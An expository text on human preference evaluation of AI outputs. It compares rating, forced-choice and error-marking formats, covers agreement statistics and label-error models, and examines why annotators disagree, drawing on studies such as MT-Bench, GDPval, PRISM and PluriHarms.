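Machine translation researchers have argued about these formats for longer than chatbot developers have, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe the early changes. A 2007 study found that annotators took longer and agreed less when they scored translations than when they ranked them. WMT, the field's annual competition, relied on rankings until 2016, when the organisers also tried direct assessment, in which people score a translation from 0 to 100. The two methods produced strongly correlated orderings of the systems. WMT adopted direct assessment in 2017 because it also showed how good each system was.

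Evaluators later began marking errors, because a single number doesn't show what is wrong with a translation. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme, a professional translator highlights each error and records its type and severity. The score is a weighted sum of the errors, in which a major error typically counts five times as much as a minor one. In a simpler version, annotators highlight the errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

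Some recent variants reintroduce comparison by showing the annotator two translations of the same text and asking them to mark the errors in both. An annotator who notices a wrong tense in one translation can then check for it in the other. This should make the marking more consistent, and each translation still receives its own score.

Error marking would be harder to apply to many chatbot responses than to translation, where a translator can check each sentence against the original. A dull poem, for example, may not contain any specific words that are wrong. Error marking is more promising for summaries, code and factual answers, where annotators can point to a false statement or a missing step.

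### Choosing a format

Forced choice is the better format for deciding which of two similar versions of a model people prefer. It avoids the problem of some annotators rating more harshly than others, and it seems to produce fewer ties than ratings. An evaluator who is concerned that style will decide the result should also collect separate ratings for some of the responses. If the two formats favour different systems, the evaluator can look at the responses that caused the difference.

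Ratings are necessary for deciding whether a system is good enough to release. Wolfert and Kucherenko recommend labelling every point on the scale and showing annotators poor and excellent examples before they start. Having the same people rate every system also helps. So does reporting how many responses got the lowest scores, because an average can hide rare but serious failures.

To rank many systems, an evaluator can either collect ratings or compare a sample of pairs. Best-worst scaling is worth considering if the responses are only a sentence or two long. Error marking is more useful for fixing a system than for ranking it.

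An evaluator who needs both an absolute score and a preference can collect the scores first, before the annotator sees the second response, because ratings given side by side may not mean the same as ratings given separately. When Bansal and colleagues had annotators score both answers together, the scores conflicted with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, again counting ties. Jeong and colleagues found that a similar sequence helped LLM judges. When GPT-4o-mini analysed each response separately before comparing them, its accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 68% to 78%, although its agreement with people on MT-Bench fell from 67% to 64%.

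## Measuring agreement and estimating label error

Most preference labels have no answer key, so evaluators usually check them by having several people judge the same pair of responses. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. With three or more annotators per item, it is the average over all pairs of annotators.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared long research reports written by AI systems. Each of the 5,651 pairs went to three of these experts, who each had to pick a winner. Two experts who judged the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time. Depending on how the disagreements arose, that figure could mean that the labels are mostly right or that they are often random guesses.

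### Correcting for chance

Two people who picked reports at random would still agree half the time. Kappa measures how far annotators get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement rate and P_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

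Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, calculates chance agreement, P_e, from how often each annotator uses each label. If one picks the report on the left 60% of the time and the other picks it 70% of the time, they will agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of pairs.

Fleiss's kappa works for any number of annotators and pools their labels. If p_j is the share of all labels in category j, then P_e = p₁² + p₂² + … For each item, the observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same label. If three annotators split two to one, the item's agreement is 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. P_o is the average of this agreement over all items.

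Lv and colleagues randomised which report appeared first, so each position should have won about half the time. P_e is then 0.5, and κ = (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.428, which is the Fleiss's kappa they published.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing labels and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. For example, "A much better" against "A slightly better" can count for less than "A much better" against "B much better". For unordered labels in a large dataset, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss's kappa. Here it is 1 − 0.286/0.5, or 0.428 again. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators and no missing labels. But alpha pools the two annotators' labels,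 so the results can differ if one of them favours a label more than the other does.

A kappa (κ) between 0.41 and 0.60 is conventionally called "moderate", though James notes that not all researchers accept such cut-offs. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, describe 0.67 as the usual threshold for acceptable data in computational linguistics. With two equally common labels, κ is 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate, so passing that threshold would take 83.5% agreement, and Lv and colleagues' experts fell well short of that.

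### When one label dominates

Annotators can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa of zero. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants act on a remembered preference at the right times. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of situations, answering mostly yes-or-no questions about the test materials.

| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Should the preference guide the answer here? | 99.25% | 0.985 |
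| Is this reply acceptable? | 87.72% | 0.728 |
| Are the two situations properly matched? | 99.50% | 0.000 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 100% | undefined |

One annotator judged the request natural and answerable in 397 of the 400 situations, and the other did so in 394. They rejected none of the same situations, so their observed agreement was 97.75%. Chance agreement is (397 × 394 + 3 × 6)/400², or 97.77%, which makes kappa slightly negative. Both annotators judged the preference still valid in every situation, so chance agreement on that question is 100% and kappa is undefined (0/0).

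The low kappa is informative because the annotators agreed that nearly all the requests were fine but did not agree on a single faulty one. The high agreement rate supports using the materials as a whole, but it gives no reason to trust either annotator to find the faulty requests. Nine rejections are too few to say much about how well they can do this.

Gwet's AC1 is an alternative designed for such lopsided data. For two labels it sets P_e to 2q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of one label, so chance agreement approaches zero as q approaches 1. For the question about requests, AC1 would be 0.98. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports a similar contrast for three annotators who labelled Danish test questions. Their pairwise agreement was 0.89, Fleiss's kappa 0.25 and AC1 0.88. A high AC1 doesn't show that annotators agree on the rare cases either, so it is better to publish the counts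 as well.

In pairwise comparisons, how the evaluator codes the choices can determine whether one label dominates. Suppose Lv and colleagues' reports had all come from one strong system and one weak one, and the strong system had won 80% of the labels. With labels coded as "left" and "right", kappa would still be 0.428. With the same labels coded by system, P_e would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa would fall to 0.11. When labels are coded by system, kappa measures whether annotators agree on which pairs are exceptions to the strong system's usual win.

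This makes kappas hard to compare across studies. The LLM judges in *From Feelings to Metrics* agreed with each other 78% of the time, more often than Lv and colleagues' experts did, but had a lower average kappa, at 0.39. These figures imply a chance agreement of roughly 64%, as expected if one of two labels made up about three-quarters of the total.

### Counting ties

A tie option allows another kind of disagreement, in which one annotator picks a winner and the other doesn't. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares AI-generated research ideas, human annotators gave exactly the same label in 44.0% of cases but chose opposite winners in 10.0%.

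MT-Bench shows the same effect. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers that six models had given to 80 questions. *MindTailor* (2026) gives the resulting human agreement as about 63% with ties and 81% without them. The following made-up results for 100 pairs would produce both figures:

- Both annotators pick the same winner on 51 pairs.
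- They pick opposite winners on 12.
- Both declare a tie on 12.
- Only one declares a tie on 25.

| Counting rule | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Only identical labels count | 63% |
| Leave out pairs with any tie | 81% |
| Half a point when only one declares a tie | 75.5% |
| Anything except opposite winners counts | 88% |

Kappa also depends on how ties are handled. If the two sides win equally often, it is 0.44 with ties as a third label and 0.62 with ties left out.

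*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, used the same half-point rule as Bansal and colleagues. Graders from the relevant occupation read a request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and justified their choices. The headline results compare AI work with a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI collected three outputs per model for each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each output, which gave nine comparisons per model on each task. The grading was not perfectly blind, since Grok's outputs, for example, occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

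Each grade H was 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, which came to 70.8%. Graders can raise this figure by declaring more ties, and two graders who called every comparison a tie would score 100%. Weighted kappa and alpha can both handle ordered labels, although Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less suitable because the grades are ordered.

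Other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better.

### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate can be turned into an estimate of label error with some strong assumptions. Suppose that one report in every pair really is better, that each expert identifies it with the same probability p, and that experts make errors independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

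a = p² + (1 − p)², and therefore p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

For a = 0.714, p is about 0.83. A majority of three experts is right when at least two of them are, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92.

On these assumptions, about 17% of individual labels and 8% of majority labels are wrong. The labels are more accurate than 71.4% agreement might suggest, because one expert's error is enough to cause a disagreement.

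The assumption of equal skill is the easiest to relax. If two experts have accuracies p₁ and p₂, then

(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) = 2a − 1.

An agreement rate of 71.4% could therefore come from two experts who are each right 83% of the time, or from one who is always right and another who is right 71.4% of the time. It could also come from two experts who are each wrong 83% of the time, since the equation has a second solution at p = 0.17.

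Shared bias does more damage. Suppose that all the experts are judging how thorough a report looks, and that the more thorough-looking report is the better one in only 80% of pairs. The 83% is then how often each expert picks the more thorough-looking report. Each expert picks the better report only 70% of the time, and a majority of three does so 75% of the time. Adding experts cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. The agreement rate is 71.4% with or without this bias, so it cannot be used to detect the problem.

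When neither report is objectively better, p has a different meaning. If 83% of the expert pool prefers one report in each pair, 17% prefers the other, and everyone is perfectly consistent, agreement is again 71.4%. A majority of three experts matches the pool's majority 92% of the time, but nobody has made an error, because the other 17% have different preferences.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman explain the same number with a different model, in which annotators always agree on easy items and guess at random on hard ones. If the two labels are equally common, kappa estimates the share of easy items. Under this model, 42.8% of the report pairs were easy and the experts guessed on the other 57.2%. The table compares the two models, assuming that hard pairs also have a right answer.

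| | Independent errors | Easy pairs and coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Single label is right | 83% | 71% |
| Majority of three is right | 92% | 71% |
| Unanimous label of three is right | 99% | 87% |
| Five annotators would all agree | 39% | 46% |

Lv and colleagues found that all three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, but this can't show which model of disagreement is closer to the truth. With three annotators and two options, the share of unanimous pairs always equals (3a − 1)/2, where a is the average pairwise agreement. This gives about 57% here, whatever causes the disagreements. Five annotators per pair would help to distinguish the models.

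Beigman Klebanov and Beigman use their model to show that a high kappa doesn't guarantee clean data. If two people label 1,000 items and agree on 900, kappa is 0.8, but up to 13.8% of the agreed labels may be random guesses that happened to match, at 95% confidence. If five people label 1,000 items and all agree on 660, kappa is only about 0.64, yet at most 5% of the agreed labels are matching guesses, because five people are much less likely than two to agree by chance.

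*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study of summaries, provides some evidence on whether majority votes help. A single labeler agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, and the majority of three labelers agreed on 77%. If labelers and researchers were all equally skilled and erred independently, the majority should have reached 78%. If the disagreements were all coin flips, agreement should have stayed at 72%. The result strongly favours independent errors over pure coin flips, at least for these summaries, but it can't rule out a bias that the labelers shared with the researchers.

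The choice of label-error model also affects the estimate of how well an AI system could predict the labels. Lv and colleagues trained a system that matched the experts' majority label on 65.7% of test pairs. They call the 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound and conclude that the system had closed most of the gap. That would be correct if the experts were choosing at random on the hard pairs. If their errors were independent, however, a perfect system would match the majority label 92% of the time, leaving much more room for improvement.

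A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, using simulated annotators who applied a shared rule noisily. The annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while a model trained on their labels had a kappa of about 0.35 with them because it learned the rule without the noise. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found a similar pattern when real people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. They agreed with each other 56.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118, but an LLM judge matched their majority 72.0% of the time.

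### Estimating each annotator's accuracy

Three annotators who judge the same pairs provide enough information to estimate each one's accuracy without an answer key. Suppose that annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%. Write s for 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The formula for unequal skill then gives three equations:

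s₁s₂ = 0.48, s₁s₃ = 0.40, s₂s₃ = 0.30.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives s₁² = 0.64, so s₁ = 0.8. Annotator 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and the other two are right 80% and 75% of the time. Annotator 1 gets the highest estimate because they agree most with the others.

The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, extends this idea to many annotators who each label only some of the items. It also gives each annotator a separate error rate for each true answer. If the labels are "left" and "right", it can therefore detect someone who is usually right when the left response is better but often wrong when the right one is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation, which alternates between two steps after starting from a rough guess such as the majority label:

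1. Treat the current answers as provisionally correct, and calculate how often each annotator gives each label for each true answer.
2. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item. The probability of answer k is proportional to π_k × θ₁ × θ₂ × …, where π_k is the overall share of items with that answer, and each θ is the chance that an annotator would give the observed label if k were correct.

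The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Items keep probabilities throughout, so an uncertain item counts partly towards each answer.

The three annotators above show why this can improve on a majority vote. Suppose both responses are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. If annotators 1 and 2 choose A and annotator 3 chooses B, the odds for A are 9 × 4 ÷ 3, or 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. If annotator 1 chooses A and the other two choose B, the odds for B are 4 × 3 ÷ 9, or 1.33 to 1, a probability of 57%. A majority vote treats these two results as equally strong.

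The method needs annotators who label some of the same items. Lv and colleagues' design would suit it well, because each expert supplied about 1,060 labels on average and any two experts shared about 140 pairs.

It also assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true answer is known, so it can't detect a bias that they all share. It can even worsen the effect of a bias that most of them share. If most annotators reward confident writing and a few check the facts, the method will tend to treat the majority's choices as the truth and give the fact-checkers less weight.

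A basic Dawid-Skene model treats every item with the same true answer as equally hard. An extension called GLAD sets the probability of a correct label to 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. When β is zero, every annotator guesses, as they do on Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's hard items.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model for preference labels that includes an annotator-specific factor θ. An annotator with θ = 1 follows the standard model exactly, and one with θ = 0 chooses at random. If θ multiplies the difference in scores, an annotator with θ = 0.5 has a 64% chance of choosing the higher-scoring response in a pair where an annotator with θ = 1 has a 76% chance. An annotator's error rate then depends on the pair, because even a careless annotator will usually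 get an obvious pair right.

Hidden check pairs give a more direct estimate of label error if their reference answers are correct. Lv and colleagues made check pairs 5% of every batch and retrained annotators who scored below 80% on them.

### Published agreement rates

Published agreement rates for AI responses often fall between 70% and 80%, but the studies measured different things. The table also includes two papers not yet described. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is the InstructGPT paper, and *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbot answers with interactive web pages.

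| Study | Year | Annotators | Options or counting rule | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Researchers with each other | Ties left out | 73% ± 4 |
| Same study | 2020 | Labelers with researchers | Ties left out | 77% ± 2 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022 | Labelers who supplied training data | Ranking of several responses | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
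| Same study | 2022 | Separate, unscreened labelers | Ranking of several responses | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | 2023 | Mostly graduate students | Tie option | 63%, or 81% without ties |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 2025 | Occupational experts | Half a point when only one declares a tie | 70.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2025 | Crowd workers with degrees | Tie option | κ = 0.525 |
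| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | 2026 | Human annotators | Tie option | 44.0% |
| Lv and colleagues | 2026 | Experts with master's degrees | Forced choice | 71.4% |

The agreement rates for the GDPval experts (70.8%) and Lv and colleagues' experts (71.4%) aren't directly comparable, because only the GDPval figure includes half points for ties. Chen and colleagues report only a kappa, which can't be converted into an agreement rate without knowing how often annotators used each label.

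The difficulty of the pairs probably matters even more. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious faults and kept the two best for each question because they wanted hard comparisons. The researchers' 73% agreement in the summarisation study comes from pairs in which the same model wrote both summaries. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. An evaluator could raise the agreement rate in any of these studies by adding more pairs in which one response is clearly better, even if the annotators were no more careful.

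Quality control can also raise agreement. Lv and colleagues admitted only people who matched at least 80% of the researchers' answers on practice pairs, and they reviewed any batch with a kappa below 0.4. But screening doesn't explain every difference. In InstructGPT, a separate group of unscreened labelers agreed 4.7 points more often than the training labelers, who had passed a screening test. Chance doesn't easily explain that gap, though the two groups may not have judged equally difficult responses.

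Using one study's agreement rate as a target for another is therefore risky. *MindTailor*, a paper on emotional support, used the MT-Bench figures as a reference for its LLM judges. A better reference would be how often people agree on the same emotional-support responses, counted in the same way.

### Asking the same person twice

Test-retest consistency is how often a person gives the same item the same label when judging it again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. They could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

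| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people judged answers to their own questions, so differences in taste or knowledge between annotators can't explain the changes. Some of the changes may have been from preferring one answer to rating the two "about the same", rather than full reversals.

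These figures are rough because there were only ten participants. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 79%. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless used only "much better" labels to build and test their reward model, which left them with 291 of 821 judgments.

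People also change their answers in other kinds of annotation. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. They repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) found that people agreed with themselves more than with each other in all but one of 17 datasets, and the exception contained many low-quality labels.

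An evaluator who measures both kinds of consistency on the same pairs can separate random changes from lasting differences between people. Suppose that annotators repeat their own forced choices 68% of the time. If they all had the same underlying preferences and random changes were independent, two different people would also agree 68% of the time. If they agree only 60% of the time, some of the disagreement must be stable. Let r be the retest rate, a the agreement rate between people, and m the share of pairs on which two people's underlying preferences match. Then

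2a − 1 = (2r − 1)(2m − 1),

which gives m ≈ 0.78. Two people would have truly different preferences on about 22% of pairs, and no amount of extra care by either of them would make those disagreements disappear.

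## Why annotators disagree

Two annotators may choose different responses for several reasons. One of them may have been careless. The prompt, or the question they were asked about the responses, may have had two reasonable readings. The annotators may have different tastes or values. Or one of them may have had no preference before being made to choose. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to tell them apart.

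Attention checks can detect the worst carelessness. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included some pairs of identical responses among those that annotators rated for similarity. Annotators gave these pairs the top score in 46 of 48 judgments and never scored them below 4 out of 5.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an underspecified prompt, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described the strengths of PostgreSQL, a database program, in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. Annotators who disagreed about these may have understood the request differently. A criterion can be ambiguous too. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether preference labels reflect real preferences, notes that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive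 to another and actionable to a third. To detect such ambiguity, evaluators can clarify the wording for half of the annotators and see whether they agree more than the rest, or ask annotators what they took the question to mean. Showing the same pair again won't detect it, because people who stick to their own reading will repeat their choices.

Other disagreements come from differences in taste and would remain after any clarification. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Annotators with a stable preference for short answers should choose the short one again a month later and tend to choose short answers to other questions too.

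People can also answer without having an opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same question months apart, their answers on several political issues were only weakly related. Later research found that people often build a preference during the task from whatever comes to mind. For example, they choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate". To detect such preferences, an evaluator can repeat a pair after a delay, swap the order of the responses, or reword the prompt without changing its meaning. Careless annotators will also fail these tests, so the evaluator needs attention checks too.

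### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted real disagreements by their apparent cause, using two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, either declaring a tie or marking one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in ratings. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

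| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
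| Both responses refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair could have several causes. The shares depend on the prompts, as the refusal categories show. Sorting the pairs took some judgment, and when three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa for the full set of causes was just under 0.6.

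Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Its last row covers errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or not minded, but no row covers annotators' carelessness. The researchers used existing labels and did not have any pair judged again. If one response is seven times as long as the other, length is a plausible reason for a split vote, but a careless click would produce the same labels.

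The number of divergent pairs doesn't settle the question either. If every pair had a better response and four annotators each independently picked the wrong one 12% of the time, they would still split on 40% of pairs. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of what to fix. Clearer prompts might remove up to a fifth of the disagreements, and telling annotators how to treat length could affect about twice as many.

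### When people disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had contradicted themselves in two existing datasets, both of which contain ratings rather than forced choices. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to language models and rated up to four responses to each opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system, most of them borderline cases, from 0 to 100.

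Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find pairs of identical or similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted the two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Both figures include differences that may have been justified. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two responses were not identical, so the annotator may have had good reason to score them differently. In a robustness check with the same similarity cut-off, the same paper reports a PRISM rate of 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 19.9%.

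The 673 observations in PluriHarms cover only seven pairs of requests. In four of these pairs, the researchers judged that the two requests differed in ways that should affect the rating. In one of the four, one request asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details the school keeps. The paper's breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator gave the higher score to the request that the researchers also considered more harmful.

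The other three pairs are a better test because a single researcher judged the requests in each to be equivalent, though others might disagree. In these pairs, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first wording scored 15 points higher on average, so many people probably reacted to it in the same way. For two requests about reverse-engineering an app, the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49, but 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart.

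For a closer look at PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 cases in which a person had given the same response from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these into four types:

- **No real preference (25 cases).** One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- **A preference formed on the spot (14 cases).** A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
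- **A failure of measurement (4 cases).** A response that merely repeated the user's message got 47 and 1, which suggests that the annotator hadn't read it the first time.
- **A real but unsettled preference (1 case).** An answer agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85.

The researchers selected these 25 cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases do not show that 57% of ratings, or of annotators, lack a real preference. Estimating that share would require knowing how often people repeated their scores.

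The sorting also depends heavily on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They treated generic content, such as greetings, as a sign of having no preference, so all 18 cases with such content were almost bound to end up in the "no real preference" group. That result is therefore weak support for their scheme, although they cite it as support. The scores for the greeting may also have depended on the other responses on the screen, since a plain greeting can look excellent beside three bad responses.

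An annotator's ratings can change while their choices stay the same. If someone scores two responses 40 and 30 one day and 80 and 70 the next, both scores have risen by 40 points but the preferred response is the same. The 68% retest rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is more relevant to forced-choice evaluation, though that retest was small and allowed ties.

### Do inconsistent annotators change the result?

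Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the overall verdicts in PluriHarms. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random groups of that person's ratings. People with a below-median ratio, whom the researchers consider more consistent, rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others. Removing the high-ratio annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

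It isn't clear how the researchers calculated that percentage. In a simulation in their appendix with five annotators per prompt, using only low-ratio annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%.

The ratio is also an indirect measure of inconsistency. An annotator who carefully distinguishes mild privacy requests from dangerous ones will give widely varying ratings within that theme, and so have a high ratio. Since the high-ratio annotators were more lenient, removing them would change some verdicts even if they all had settled views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtered labels would produce a better reward model.

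Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently, and because they vary with wording and content. This makes constant carelessness unlikely, but occasional lapses remain plausible. Annotators probably pay least attention to greetings and thank-yous, which supplied many of the most inconsistent scores.

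A more technical objection is that richer statistical models could account for the noise, for example by giving each annotator a separate error rate. The researchers accept that such models exist but reply that the causes of the noise need different treatment. An evaluator should exclude or give less weight to an answer that reflects no preference, but should reword a confusing question. They add that the errors lean towards leniency and so don't resemble ordinary random noise. The first point is convincing, but the second matters less for forced choice, which largely cancels out differences in how harshly annotators judge.

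Averaging over many labels wouldn't remove inconsistencies caused by a shared reaction to wording, such as the one to the reactor requests. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that testing for inconsistencies by repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250 to the cost. They say they don't know how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they harm the final model.

### Background and culture

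Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent people were, so evaluators can't avoid inconsistency by recruiting people with particular traits. A person's background could still affect which responses they prefer.

Annotators' age seems to affect how they rank models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in pairs, with the option of a tie. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so small differences could move them several places.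 Participants also chose their own topics, so the age groups' rankings may have differed partly because they asked about different things.

Kirk and colleagues found similar shifts by region in PRISM. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a lot, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

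Group membership nevertheless explains little of the variation between individual judgments. The available estimates come mostly from ratings and yes-or-no labels, not from choices between responses:

- In PluriHarms, annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Features of the requests explained 27.3%.
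- *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that personal characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in many language-labelling tasks.
- For social media posts about US elections, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports associations that imply that political ideology explained about 7% of the variance in whether people labelled a post as speculation, but only 0.5% for conspiracy.

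The PluriHarms figures understate how much annotators' backgrounds contribute to disagreement, because they are shares of the total variance, much of which comes from some requests being more harmful than others. If lasting differences between annotators made up 10% of the total variance, traits that explained 2.3% of the total would account for almost a quarter of those differences.

The effect of annotators' background also depends on the task. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised labels for toxic language to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of its datasets. By contrast, *HumT DumT* (2025) detected no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models in the slight preference of people in PRISM for less human-like responses. Background probably matters more when people judge insults than when they judge tone. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey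 of annotator disagreement, points out that background may also affect how people read an ambiguous text. Background and ambiguity can therefore both contribute to the same disagreement.

Two groups of annotators can prefer different systems even when group membership explains little of the variance in individual choices. Suppose that system A wins 56% of comparisons with system B among younger people and 44% among an equal number of older people. The two groups favour different systems, yet age explains only 0.06²/0.25, or 1.4%, of the variance in choices. Two people from the same age group agree 51% of the time, and two people from different groups agree 49% of the time. Knowing a person's age therefore barely helps to predict that person's choice, although it does help to predict which system a large group of people that age will favour.

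Differences within countries can be large too. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants picked one of four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts (a 4-AFC task). For most prompts, the researchers prepared three of the responses to represent the two ends and the middle of a value scale. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasising security to emphasising personal autonomy. In every country, people's average positions centred near the middle, but a substantial share lay towards each end.

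Some of this spread must be noise. Each average covers about seven prompts, and a person who chose at random among the three prepared responses would land in the outer 30% at one end or the other about a quarter of the time. The survey therefore shows that people in the same country choose differently, but it doesn't show how much of that difference is noise.

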